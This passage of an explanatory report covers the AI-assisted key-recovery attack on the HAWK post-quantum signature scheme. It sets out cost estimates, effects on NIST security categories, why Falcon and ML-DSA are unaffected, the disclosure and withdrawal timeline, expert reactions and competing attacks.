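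Running the whole attack also made the result easier to trust. Anthropic says it was much easier to verify than the AES attack, which nobody can run in full and took two researchers nearly a month to check. As of 29 July 2026, The Hacker News had found no independent reproduction of the HAWK-256 recovery. But the released program can generate new HAWK-256 keys and attack them, so anyone with a large enough server can repeat the test without relying on Anthropic's examples.

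The program rejects keys of any other official size. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, where the theorem requires solving SVP in dimension 257.

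## What the attack costs and which schemes it reaches

The attack lowers the estimated number of logic gates needed to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The halving refers to the dimension of the hard computations, the SVP calls, which drops from about n to n/2 + 1. Halving the work itself would remove only one bit of security. Because the work grows exponentially with the dimension, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had expected an attack of this kind to "halve the number of security bits". The proven reduction is smaller than that, but the heuristic one comes close.

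| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksize, designers' estimate | 211 | 452 | 940 |
| SVP dimension, proven attack | 129 | 257 | 513 |
| Blocksize, heuristic estimate of the attack | 92 | 205 | 432 |
| Total gates, designers' estimate | not stated | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| Total gates, proven attack | not stated | at most 2¹⁰⁸ | at most 2¹⁸² |
| Total gates, heuristic estimate of the attack | not stated | 2^80.8 | 2^146.5 |
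| Share of the exponent left, proven | | 72% | 63% |
| Share of the exponent left, heuristic | | 54% | 51% |

Even the dimension doesn't quite halve in the proven attack, since 257 is 57 per cent of 452. The designers' blocksizes, such as 452, are predictions for the old attack. They are somewhat below n because the rule that BKZ needs a blocksize of about n becomes exact only as lattices grow very large. The 257 isn't reduced in this way, because it is the dimension at which the theorem guarantees success.

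### How the totals arise

Each total is the cost of one SVP call multiplied by the number of calls. Bos and colleagues first subtract some "dimensions for free". A sieve can work in a slightly smaller projected lattice, because its long list of short vectors usually includes one that extends to the full solution. For HAWK-512 this saves 40 of the 452 dimensions. They round down to a multiple of eight, which gives 408, and take the cost of a sieve of that size, 2¹⁴¹ gates, from a published table. They assume that BKZ needs at least n calls, and n is 512, or 2⁹, so the total is 2¹⁵⁰ gates.

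Straznickas and Weis apply the same method to dimension 257, where the sieve dimension is 224 and each call takes 2^86 gates. Their proof allows for up to 2^21.9 (about four million) calls, spread over one run on the cocycle lattice and at most two runs on the lattices that lead to the key. For HAWK-1024, each call takes 2^157.8 gates and there are up to 17 million calls.

Comparing call counts favours the old attack, because the designers' n is a minimum, while the four million is a worst case that practical attacks should never approach. In the HAWK-256 experiment, a single sieve that gradually increased its dimension replaced the whole first run. The work per call falls from 2¹⁴¹ to 2⁸⁶ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁷⁸ to 2¹⁵⁸ for HAWK-1024, which reduces the exponents to 61 and 57 per cent of their previous values.

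Both sides omit the ordinary arithmetic between SVP calls, the work of moving up through smaller sieves and blocksizes (a factor of about 2⁵), and a hidden overhead of similar size in the sieving algorithm. Including the last two would add roughly ten bits to every total and hardly change the gap. Counting memory access, which both sides also omit, would probably widen the gap because a sieve's memory also grows exponentially with its dimension.

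These figures are all for classical computers. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) cites a running time of 2^(0.257β) for sieving on a quantum computer, compared with 2^(0.292β) on a classical one. In dimension β = 257, that is 2⁶⁶ steps instead of 2⁷⁵, provided the quantum computer has a suitable quantum memory.

### The heuristic estimate

The theorem's dimension is probably higher than an attacker needs. Straznickas and Weis also estimate the blocksize at which ordinary BKZ would find a shortest vector of the cocycle lattice, using the same kind of formula that gave a blocksize of about n for HAWK's own lattice.

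The formula gives a blocksize of 205 for HAWK-512. This is lower than n/2 because the √2 directions make the cocycle lattice sparser than a plain grid. At this lower density, a shortest vector in a typical lattice would be about 19 per cent longer than at the plain grid's density, but V's length is unchanged. One call takes 2^71.8 gates, and 512 calls take 2^80.8.

This estimate is less certain than the theorem. Straznickas and Weis say the blocksize could be off by about ten, or 2.4 bits, but that margin comes from simulations of HAWK's original lattice, and they ran none for the cocycle lattice. The HAWK-256 experiment doesn't test the predicted blocksize of 92 directly, because the program stopped BKZ at blocksize 44 and then ran one much larger sieve. The estimate also assumes that the attack descends through smaller ring degrees, as the program does. Solving the fixed lattice in one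 step would raise the totals to 2^85.5 and 2^153.6.

The difference between the proven and heuristic figures matters most for HAWK-512. A machine that evaluated a billion billion gates a second would need about ten million years for 2¹⁰⁸ gates, but less than a month for 2^80.8. The overheads that both sides leave out would raise that month to roughly 70 years, not counting memory. Anthropic says HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack. HAWK-1024 has a large margin, but the margin for HAWK-512 may be thin.

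### Three sets of figures for HAWK-256

Anthropic's announcement says that people thought recovering a HAWK-256 key would cost 2⁶⁴, and that Mythos Preview demonstrated a cost of 2³⁸. In the paper, the cost falls from 2⁶² to 2³⁸ under Core-SVP, which counts only a single SVP call and estimates its cost as 2^(0.292β). The paper's gate count for a single call falls from 2⁷⁴ to 2⁵².

Anthropic's 2³⁸ is evidently the Core-SVP figure, since 0.292 × 129 is about 38. The same calculation doesn't produce the 2⁶⁴, because 0.292 × 211 is about 62. The 2⁶⁴ may be the 64 bits of security that the designers intended, but it would also fit a blocksize of 220, which Bos and colleagues obtained with a rougher method. Anthropic does not say which it used.

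"Demonstrated" is also too strong, because 2³⁸ is the output of a formula. The actual recovery took a few hours on 96 cores, or roughly 2⁵² clock cycles, whereas a single 3 GHz core runs 2³⁸ cycles in about a minute and a half. Core-SVP is useful for comparing attacks but leaves out too much to predict a running time. By any of the three measures, HAWK-256 lost 22 to 26 bits, well under half of its original security.

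### NIST's security categories

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* estimates that the AES key searches defining categories 1, 3 and 5 take 2¹⁴³, 2²⁰⁷ and 2²⁷² classical gates. The first figure comes from testing 2¹²⁸ possible keys at about 2¹⁵ gates each.

Before the attack, HAWK-512 exceeded the category 1 threshold by seven bits, and HAWK-1024 exceeded the category 5 threshold by sixteen. HAWK-512 is now at least 35 bits below the threshold for category 1, the lowest category, and 62 bits below it by the heuristic estimate. HAWK-1024's proven figure of 2^182 lies between the thresholds for categories 1 and 3. Its heuristic figure of 2^146.5 exceeds the category 1 threshold by only 3.5 bits, not much more than the estimate's margin of error.

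The memory that sieving needs would not necessarily preserve either version's security claim. A scheme must meet the threshold on every measure that NIST considers relevant, so a high memory requirement does not make up for a low gate count. NIST also tells submitters to be especially conservative when the complexity of the best known attack has recently dropped. By that standard, HAWK-1024 could now claim category 1 at most.

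### The price of longer keys

The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore HAWK's security. This was not an option for SIKE, an earlier NIST candidate broken in 2022 by a polynomial-time attack. Cryptography Engineering's *Summary of the HAWK attack* traces HAWK's weakness to the designers' estimate of how hard their lattice problem was. The designers' proof about forgery is still correct.

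HAWK's ring degree must be a power of two, so the next size up from 512 is 1,024. By the heuristic estimate, breaking HAWK-1024 now takes 2^146.5 gates, close to the 2^150 that HAWK-512 was supposed to require. This agrees with Anthropic's remark that HAWK's keys would have to double in size. The public key more than doubles in bytes, because it has twice as many coefficients and each takes up an average of 12.7 bits instead of 10.7.

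| Size in bytes | Public key | Signature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2,440 | 1,221 | 3,661 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |

HAWK-512 was almost the same size as Falcon-512 and much easier to implement. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) calls HAWK the natural "Falcon but with integer signing" candidate. HAWK-1024 keeps the integer arithmetic but is 2.3 times the size of Falcon-512. It is only 71 bytes smaller than ML-DSA-44, which also uses integer arithmetic and has been a standard since 2024.

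HAWK-1024 and ML-DSA-44 are now also close in estimated security. The heuristic blocksize for HAWK-1024 is 394 after subtracting the dimensions for free. According to Bos and colleagues, the designers of Dilithium, which became ML-DSA, consider that same blocksize sufficient for category 2, the category of ML-DSA-44.

HAWK-1024's one remaining clear advantage over ML-DSA-44 would be its signature, which is about half as long. That helps when the verifier already has the public key. But Falcon-512's signature is even shorter, and NIST had asked new lattice schemes to "significantly outperform" both ML-DSA and Falcon or add substantial security properties.

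The larger size would also be slower. In the designers' tests on a laptop processor, signing took 85,000 clock cycles with HAWK-512 and 181,000 with HAWK-1024, and checking a signature took 148,000 and 303,000. Generating a key pair took about five times as long with HAWK-1024 and needed 27 kilobytes of memory instead of 14, a drawback on the small devices for which HAWK was most attractive.

Reaching category 5 would probably require a ring degree of 2,048, which HAWK's designers never specified. If the sizes kept growing at the same rate, a public key and signature would total about 8,500 bytes, more than the 7,219 bytes of ML-DSA-87, the standard's category 5 version.

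Another possible repair is to raise the module rank, for example by building keys from triples of polynomials instead of pairs. The attack's published construction wouldn't apply directly, because it relies on the adjugate of a 2×2 matrix being linear in the entries, while the adjugate of a 3×3 matrix contains products of entries. But the public key would need a larger Gram matrix, which would again increase its size.

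### Why Falcon and the lattice standards are unaffected

Falcon uses the same number system as HAWK, so it also has the map τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ. Falcon's secret key, like HAWK's, is a 2×2 matrix of polynomials. But Straznickas and Weis give two reasons why their construction fails on Falcon.

One reason the attack does not reach Falcon is that Falcon does not publish a Gram matrix. Its public key is the quotient h = g/f, with coefficients reduced modulo q = 12,289. Different secret bases with the same h can have different Gram matrices, so an attacker can't write down the Gram condition, which supplies half of the equations for the cocycle lattice. The inverse condition alone leaves a lattice of rank 2n, which is no improvement.

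The other is that Falcon's secret matrix has determinant q instead of 1. Its inverse therefore contains fractions, and clearing them means multiplying V by q. The resulting matrix is 12,289 times as long as V is in HAWK. It is longer than the expected shortest vector in a random lattice of the same density, so lattice reduction should not be expected to find it. The attacker would do better to look for (f, g) directly.

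The four polynomials in a HAWK key are all of similar size, but in Falcon f and g are short while F and G are long. Straznickas and Weis consider any expression that, like V, combines these polynomials and their images under the substitutions for ζ and has a length that does not depend on the size of the secret. In Falcon, such an expression must balance short factors against long ones, which makes it at least about as long as q. The argument applies to all NTRU-type schemes and rules out this family of constructions, but it leaves open whether some other use of τ could work. Straznickas and Weis tried several other uses, and each either reduced to a known attack or did not apply to Falcon.

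The signature standard ML-DSA and the key-exchange standard ML-KEM also work with polynomials in a power-of-two cyclotomic field. But they rely on a different problem, learning with errors, in which the public key is a set of linear equations with small random errors added. An attacker isn't looking for a hidden rotation of a known grid and doesn't have a Gram matrix of a secret basis to start from.

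The same difference can protect HAWK from attacks on other schemes. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) presents recovery methods for seven other families of lattice schemes. These methods do not cover HAWK because they search for a short pair of polynomials in a public lattice defined modulo q, whereas an attacker on HAWK must find a basis with a given Gram matrix.

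### Which number systems evade the attack

HAWK could in principle move to a different cyclotomic field. Such a field is generated by a root of unity ζ, whose order m is called the conductor. For HAWK-n, m = 2n. The allowed substitutions replace ζ with ζᵃ, where a has no common factor with m. A substitution undoes itself when a² leaves remainder 1 on division by m. Complex conjugation, with a = m − 1, always undoes itself, but the attack needs another substitution that does too.

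For m = 8, the values 3, 5 and 7 all give involutions, since their squares, 9, 25 and 49, each leave remainder 1 when divided by 8. These are the three involutions of the smallest HAWK case, n = 4. For m = 7, the squares of 2, 3, 4 and 5 leave remainders 4, 2, 2 and 4, so only 6, which is conjugation, gives an involution. For m = 12, 5 and 7 give involutions in addition to conjugation.

Straznickas and Weis prove that, apart from the trivial cases m = 1, 2 and 4, the only conductors m without an extra involution are powers of an odd prime and twice such powers. The construction therefore applies to fields with conductor 12 or 15, but not to those with conductor 7, 9 or 14.

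For other conductors that have the extra involution, V is still a shortest vector of its cocycle lattice, but the proof that the attacker can find it with half-dimension SVP calls covers only powers of two. Straznickas and Weis expect ordinary lattice reduction to succeed whenever the conductor has a small prime factor, based on preliminary calculations for small conductors of the form 4p, with p an odd prime, and 3 times a power of two. For example, the conductor 2,304, which is 9 times 256, would give a ring degree of 768, between HAWK's two main sizes, but its small prime factors mean that choosing it would probably not avoid the attack.

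A prime conductor would offer only partial protection, because the weaker version of the attack, which uses conjugation alone, works in every cyclotomic field. For conductors such as 769 and 1,153, Straznickas and Weis estimate that it lowers the required blocksize to 72 or 73 per cent of its previous value. The powers of ζ are also not at right angles in prime-conductor fields, so the polynomials do not form the plain whole-number grid that HAWK's simple signing method relies on.

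## 28 and 29 July 2026: disclosure, confirmation and withdrawal

HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. They had known about the attack for at least four weeks, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

### Advance notice in June

The designers learned of the attack within seven weeks of 14 May, when NIST moved HAWK into its third round. Anthropic says it followed responsible disclosure, the practice of telling the people who can fix a flaw before making it public. This usually protects users while a company prepares a patch. HAWK had no users, but the notice gave its designers time to check the mathematics before they had to respond publicly.

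Anthropic also asked academics to confirm its findings and sent advance copies to partners in the US government and industry. It hasn't named these partners or said whether NIST was among them. With HAWK, the researchers could publish everything at once, including a working program, without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic raised, but didn't answer, the harder question of what researchers should do if a model finds an attack on a system that people already rely on.

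### Seventeen hours in public

On Tuesday 28 July, Anthropic released its announcement, the paper and the code. At the same time, one of its researchers posted the attack under the paper's title to pqc-forum, the public mailing list for discussing NIST's candidates. The researcher gave the new estimates of the work needed to attack HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and said that Falcon, ML-DSA and other lattice schemes were unaffected. The researcher also thanked the HAWK team for helping to verify the result. The Hacker News pointed out that this left it unclear whether the team had reviewed the proof, run the program or both.

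The first independent confirmation came from Daniel Apon, who had also taken part in the forum's discussion of HAWK in May. Qtonic Quantum, citing the thread, says he replied about five hours after the post, on the same evening. The Hacker News, in an article that gives HAWK's status as of 29 July, found no replies when it checked, but it may have checked before Apon replied. Qtonic Quantum's account is more reliable because it was writing on 30 July and could draw on the exchange from both days.

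In five hours, a specialist could follow the construction and try it on small lattices, but would barely have time to repeat the HAWK-256 demonstration, which takes nearly four hours on 96 processor cores. As of early August, *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) had found no public third-party reproduction of the full attack. Apon therefore probably checked the mathematics or a smaller case.

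The designers announced HAWK's withdrawal on the forum the next morning, Wednesday 29 July. On the HAWK website, Bos and colleagues confirmed that the attack "approximately halves the block size required in lattice reduction" to recover an equivalent key. They added that simple remedies, such as doubling the parameters or using higher-rank modules, would make HAWK "uncompetitive compared to other (standardized) lattice candidates".

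NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate earlier that day. It then updated its *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page to say that the submission team had withdrawn the scheme. The team made the decision itself, so NIST did not have to rule on the attack.

The 17 hours are therefore a poor measure of how long experts need to judge such a result. The designers had between four and eight weeks, depending on when in June they received the attack. Their notice doesn't give the date they decided to withdraw, which may have been before the attack became public.

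### A key that anyone can test

Key recovery is unusually easy to verify. A sceptic can generate a HAWK-256 key pair, hand over only the public key, and ask for a signature on a message they choose. If HAWK's ordinary software accepts the signature, the attack has produced a working key, even if the paper's proofs contain a mistake. Checking the signature takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, although recovering the key takes hours.

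Nobody can run the same test on HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, because the attack would take too long. For those sizes, the evidence consists of the theorem and the estimates of how much computation the attack needs. The designers were well qualified to judge both, since one of them had invented the algorithm that the proof adapts and together they had written the model used for the estimates. In their notice, they endorse the halved blocksize but don't mention the exact number of gates.

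Anthropic's companion result concerns AES-128, the standard cipher for encrypting data. It made the best known attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attacker still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen inputs. That is far too many to run as a test, so checking the method took nearly a month, although the model had found it in about a week.

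This difference matters because language models also produce convincing mistakes. Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, on 29 July that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. He called verification the new bottleneck. Computer-checkable proofs would help, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

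Participants in the forum thread reached a similar view within hours. Some wanted AI-assisted attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. One called for common rules for judging such claims, warning that people would otherwise face more claims than they could assess. The HAWK attack already had a working demonstration, partly because the scheme's designers had published HAWK-256 as a target for such demonstrations.

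### What the first experts made of it

Green seems to have written his post before hearing of the withdrawal, since he says only that NIST is now very unlikely to standardise HAWK. He considers the HAWK attack much more important than the AES result because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard.

The attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, which made Green more concerned because he thinks AI is best at applying known tools thoroughly. If existing methods could expose a weakness in one scheme, they may do so in others. When Green asked Claude for its opinion, it called the result "a little embarrassing for the field" because none of the ingredients was exotic. Claude is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's work, but cryptographers who know the field have said much the same about the ingredients.

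Green expects AI to have more success against public-key schemes than against ciphers such as AES. A cipher's designers can make it messy enough to leave no neat mathematical structure for an attacker to use. Public-key schemes need such structure because they rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret. Only a few suitable problems are known, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the oldest for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. HAWK fits this argument well because the polynomial structure that made its keys compact also produced the symmetry that exposed them.

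He nevertheless thinks the timing is good, because the world is still replacing RSA and elliptic curves, and this is the best moment to find weaknesses in the new schemes. That is true of HAWK, which was still a candidate when it was broken. It is less reassuring for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, which are already standards, although this attack doesn't affect them.

Cong Ling, who had worked on rival attacks on HAWK, called the result "a historic moment in cryptology" in a forum message of 30 July that Saarinen reproduces. Ling wrote that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis and suggested that, in the worst case, it might break every cryptosystem that people have designed.

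A single attack that built on a published theorem and does not work against other schemes cannot support such a broad prediction. Green was more measured, saying that the result was very impressive but not yet superintelligent cryptanalysis. In his own research, models help up to a fairly sharp limit and are useless beyond it, although that limit keeps moving outwards. Ling also drew a narrower, more defensible lesson, that people make mistakes and work more slowly than AI.

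### Broken or weakened?

Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) reported that the flaw had rendered HAWK "broken". Green disagreed with such descriptions, writing that the attack does not break the real HAWK "in the sci-fi sense". Ducas similarly said in Leiden University's article that HAWK was not completely broken but that its specific design was less secure than hoped.

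The two sides mean different things by "broken". In everyday use, a signature scheme is broken if somebody can forge its signatures, and nobody can do this for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024. But cryptographers often call a scheme broken once an attack beats the security its designers claimed, even if no computer could carry out the attack. Both versions are broken by that standard, since neither still reaches the NIST category it was designed for.

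"Weakened" is a safer word than "broken" for most readers, who may take "broken" to mean that forgeries are possible now. Only HAWK-256 is broken in both senses. SIKE, an earlier candidate, was completely broken. Once researchers had found the flaw, a laptop could break the scheme in an hour, and longer keys could not fix it.

### Could longer keys have saved HAWK?

Green, like Anthropic, wrote that doubling the keys could fix HAWK in theory. The third round also had nearly two years left. On this view, the designers withdrew a scheme they could have repaired.

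The HAWK team answered that a repaired HAWK would no longer be worth choosing. Before they withdrew the scheme, a forum participant had pointed out that HAWK-1024 was about as large as the existing standard ML-DSA-44.

Qtonic Quantum goes further and argues, unconvincingly, that HAWK was already marginal because the objection about its size predated the attack. Before the attack, HAWK-1024 was a candidate for NIST's highest security category, where ML-DSA needs nearly twice as much space. NIST said in the May status report, which Saarinen quotes, that it had advanced HAWK for its strong performance and because it needs only integer arithmetic. The comparison with ML-DSA-44 became damaging only after the attack lowered HAWK-1024's security.

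Moving to higher-rank modules would have meant a new design, which other researchers would then have had to study.

### What the headlines got wrong

The attack put no real systems in danger. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one had to replace keys or install a patch. Both keys that Anthropic recovered belonged to HAWK-256, the challenge set, which people would not have used in practice.

Most of the early coverage included these facts, though not always in the headline. Constantin (2026) stated in the summary of *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* that the findings affected no production systems. The headline is accurate for HAWK, whose design had a flaw that expert review had missed, but less accurate for AES, because the attack covers only a shortened version of the cipher.

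The Ars Technica headline is accurate, since the attack did put HAWK out of the competition. The article's author, Dan Goodin, warned that the results were incremental and that both attacks were on weakened versions. The second caveat is only partly right for HAWK, because the demonstration used a weakened version but the theorem also covers the full-size versions. The designers withdrew the scheme because of the theorem's implications for those versions. The article also dates the announcement and the withdrawal to Monday and Tuesday, each a day too early.

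Goodin added that it was hard to know how much of Anthropic's reporting was marketing hype. This is a reasonable concern about the company's description of how independently its model worked, for which outsiders have little evidence. It doesn't apply to the attack itself, because HAWK's designers had strong reason to look for an error and confirmed the result even though that meant giving up their own scheme.

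TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* confuses the finished program's running time with the time it took to discover the attack. The program recovers a key in under four hours, but finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. The article's summary also refers to a "seven-round HAWK-256 test", which never existed. The seven rounds come from the AES result.

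## June and July 2026: other attacks on HAWK

At least three other groups were working on key-recovery attacks on HAWK in the same weeks as Anthropic. In June, four researchers, three of them at Imperial College London, proposed an attack that would have broken HAWK completely, but they had miscalculated its running time. By the end of July, Hengyi Luo had announced an attack that requires solving SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1, and Guilhem Mureau and Alice Pellet-Mary had reached the same dimension with different tools. Both results improved on the n + 1 of Ducas's algorithm, but Anthropic's attack requires only n/2 + 1.

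### Guessing until the problem is easy

Chevignard and colleagues had turned HAWK key recovery into a quaternion problem that had no known efficient algorithm. On 25 June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues argued in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* that some instances of this problem are unusually easy, and that an attacker can keep generating new instances from the same public key until an easy one turns up.

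To make a new instance, the attacker picks a random change of basis U with short entries and replaces the public key Q with U\*QU. This is the Gram matrix of BU, so multiplying a key for the new matrix by U⁻¹ gives a key for the old one. The change of basis keeps the same lattice but gives a different quaternion problem. With the toy key from the plane, subtracting the second basis vector from the first replaces (5, 3) with (−3, −2), and the top-left entry of the Gram matrix changes from 34 to 13.

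An instance is easy if the attacker can move it into F, a smaller number system inside the quaternions where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The attacker constructs an ideal there. If the ideal is principal, meaning that it consists of all the multiples of one element, an algorithm by Lenstra and Silverberg finds that element in polynomial time. Otherwise, the attacker picks another U and tries again. Every step is fast, but Saarinen points out that the attack takes polynomial time only if the number of repetitions is also polynomial.

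Nelson and colleagues estimated that the loop would call Lenstra and Silverberg's algorithm roughly n³ times, or about 2²⁷ times for HAWK-512. An attack that fast would have been far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's, and longer keys would not have protected the scheme. The estimate depended on four unproven assumptions about number theory. Nelson and colleagues considered these assumptions very plausible but had not yet tested them, so they said they were not claiming to have broken HAWK.

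### The ideals left out of the count

The fourth assumption, about the chance that the attacker's ideal is principal, was wrong. The attacker knows the ideal's norm, which is the product of the ideal and its conjugate. Nelson and colleagues counted about n ideals in F with that norm. If one of them is principal and the attacker's ideal is effectively a random choice among them, the chance of success is about 1/n.

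On 30 June, after discussions with Daniel Apon and Saarinen, they added a correction to the preprint's abstract. The count should have included the many fractional ideals, so the algorithm appears to take longer than polynomial time.

A fractional ideal is one that allows denominators, such as the set of all whole-number multiples of 1/2. Denominators make it possible to change an ideal without changing its norm. For example, in the system of numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole, only one ideal has norm 1 if denominators aren't allowed. If they are, multiplying an ideal by (3 + 4i)/5 gives a different ideal with the same norm, because (3 + 4i)/5 times its conjugate (3 − 4i)/5 is 1. The fraction (5 + 12i)/13 also works, as do infinitely many others. With so many ideals on the list, knowing that one of them is principal gives the attacker almost no information about their own ideal.

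The class number of F is a better guide to the attacker's chances. Number theorists sort ideals into classes, with all the principal ideals in one class, and the class number is the number of classes. If the attacker's ideal is about equally likely to fall into any class, the loop has to run roughly as many times as there are classes. Saarinen measured both the success rate and the class number for very small keys.

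| n | Trials | Successes | Typical class number (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,467 | 17 | 242 |
| 16 | 51 | 0 | 87,330 |

The success rate at n = 8 is about one in 145, roughly what would be expected from a class number of 242. The lack of successes at n = 16 is weak evidence by itself, because even at the n = 8 rate, 51 trials would produce a success only about 30 per cent of the time. The class numbers are stronger evidence because they grew about 360-fold when n doubled, and Saarinen expects them to keep growing like n raised to a multiple of n.

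Saarinen (2026), in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, added a computer-checked argument that the attack takes longer than polynomial time. The argument depends on explicit assumptions that the computer did not prove. Nelson and colleagues report that other tests supported the remaining three assumptions, so the attack's only known fault is the number of attempts it needs.

AI helped to find the mistake, as Saarinen built his test version of the attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The correction came five days after the preprint. By the end of that month, Anthropic had also privately sent HAWK's designers a serious claim against their scheme, which was correct.

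### Luo's attack and the GPT-5.6 draft

Hengyi Luo's *Adjoint-lattice reduction for the HAWK Gram-factor problem* is about key recovery, since recovering a HAWK key means finding B from the Gram matrix B\*B. Luo was also the first author of the 2024 paper that reported the discovery of HAWK's symplectic map. Mureau and Pellet-Mary list Luo's attack and Anthropic's as the two other attacks that researchers had announced on NIST's forum by 30 July. They report that Luo's attack requires solving SVP in dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512.

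Luo's attack is very probably the second AI-assisted attack that Qtonic Quantum (2026) describes without naming its author. According to that account, a researcher wrote in the forum thread about Anthropic's attack that they had used GPT-5.6 to produce another attack on HAWK, with a different mathematical approach, and a coding agent to implement it. The researcher's draft was dated 17 July, and the result was weaker than Anthropic's. Luo's attack fits this description, and Mureau and Pellet-Mary knew of no other candidate on the forum.

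Qtonic Quantum stresses that the draft was dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic announced its attack and published its paper on 28 July. The draft could not have used that paper, which suggests that the two discoveries were independent. Anthropic had sent its attack to HAWK's designers by the end of June, so the draft's date does not show that GPT-5.6 found its attack first.

Qtonic Quantum also takes the coincidence as evidence that the ability to find such attacks is spreading beyond one laboratory. That is reasonable, since Mythos Preview was not the only model that could help with a real attack on HAWK. But Anthropic's operator was not a lattice specialist, whereas Luo had already published a discovery about HAWK's symmetries. A model that helps an expert finish an attack may not be able to find one for a non-specialist, and Qtonic Quantum does not say which ideas came from GPT-5.6.

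### A rotation that leaves the number 1 in place

Mureau and Pellet-Mary both contributed to the 2025 reduction to quaternions. Their new attack, dated 30 July, starts from that reduction and removes a quarter of the dimensions.

A quaternion has the form x₀ + x₁i + x₂j + x₃k, where k = ij. In HAWK's case, x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are numbers from the real part of HAWK's number system, and each takes n/2 coefficients to write down. A quaternion therefore has 2n coefficients, the same as a pair of HAWK polynomials. The secret polynomials f and g combine into a single quaternion, α = f + gj.

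The attack lowers the rank in four steps.

1. Use the 2025 reduction to compute the ideal generated by α from the public key.
2. From this ideal, compute a second lattice, which contains αxα⁻¹ for every x in the ordinary grid of quaternions. This takes only linear algebra.
3. Observe that replacing x with αxα⁻¹ changes no lengths, because the length of α cancels. The second lattice is therefore a rotated copy of the grid. The attacker knows both lattices but not the rotation.
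4. Observe that α·1·α⁻¹ = 1. The rotation leaves the number 1 where it is, along with everything else in the x₀ direction. The attacker already knows what happens there, so only the quaternions with x₀ = 0 matter.

Mathematicians call quaternions with x₀ = 0 "trace-zero", which explains the paper's title. These quaternions have three parts instead of four, so the rank falls from 2n to 3n/2.

With the toy key, f = 5 and g = 3, so α = 5 + 3j. The rotation leaves 1 and j unchanged. It sends i to (8i − 15k)/17 and k to (15i + 8k)/17. Both images still have length 1 because 8² + 15² = 17².

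### From the rotation to the key

The attacker must now find the shortest vectors of a lattice of rank 3n/2. The lattice has the shape Z^(n+1) ⊕ √2·Z^(n/2−1), so Ducas's proof fails for the same reason as on Anthropic's cocycle lattice. Mureau and Pellet-Mary repair the proof the same way Straznickas and Weis do. The largest SVP instance has dimension 3n/4 + 1.

The shortest vectors include i′, the rotated copy of i. For n of at least 4, the attacker can recognise it because i′ and its negative are the only shortest vectors that anticommute with all the others. This means that swapping the order of multiplication flips the sign of the product. Since i′ = αiα⁻¹, the secret α is a solution of

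i′X = Xi,

which is a linear equation. Its solutions are α multiplied by any number in HAWK's own number system, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Gentry and Szydlo's method works there and removes the unwanted factor. Mureau and Pellet-Mary therefore don't need to extend that method to quaternions. They use lattice reduction to solve the quaternion part of the problem and leave only a part that the old method can handle.

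Their program replaces Gentry and Szydlo's method with a faster one. It also looks for j′, the rotated copy of j, and adds the equation j′X = Xj. It tries each shortest vector as j′ and detects a wrong guess when a number that should be a square is not one. For the toy key, j′ is j itself. The two equations then allow only multiples of 5 + 3j, and the public value 34 = 5² + 3² fixes the multiple up to sign.

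For HAWK, the whole argument is a theorem that relies on no unproven assumptions. It also doesn't need the special elements that the 2025 reduction required as advice.

### Tests on a laptop

Mureau and Pellet-Mary tested the later part of their attack on a personal laptop.

| n | Lattice reduction | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 32 | LLL | all tests succeeded | just under 2 seconds |
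| 64 | BKZ, blocksize 5 | all tests succeeded | about 20 seconds |
| 128 | BKZ, blocksize 30 | 3 of 10 tests succeeded | about 2 hours |

The seven failures at n = 128 were software errors during BKZ, not wrong answers. The tests began with the rotated lattice from step 2 instead of a HAWK public key, and at n = 128 some used secrets chosen to be easier. The tests show that the new part of the attack works, but they are much weaker evidence than Anthropic's recovery of HAWK-256 keys.

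Anthropic's program took 8.6 minutes on one core at n = 128. The two times are only roughly comparable, because the programs use different software and start from different points. But some of the gap is expected, because at this size the French attack has to reduce a lattice of rank 192, while Anthropic's has to reduce one of rank 128.

### Reach beyond HAWK

Mureau and Pellet-Mary's method applies to more lattices than the other two attacks, which are specific to HAWK's lattice of polynomial pairs. It lowers the rank of module-LIP from 2n to 3n/2 for any lattice that has rank 2 over HAWK's number system and lies in the same space of pairs. Changing the lattice while keeping the number system would therefore not restore the problem's full difficulty.

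This general version is weaker because other lattices may not be box-shaped, so Ducas's algorithm no longer halves the dimension of the SVP instances. It is also weaker because its proof depends on Weber's conjecture, an 1886 claim that every ideal in the real part of the number system is principal. Mureau and Pellet-Mary cite a 2026 preprint that proves the conjecture for all the sizes HAWK uses.

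### The attacks compared

Mureau and Pellet-Mary state their results in terms of m = 2n, the order of ζ. The comparison of the proven attacks below uses n throughout.

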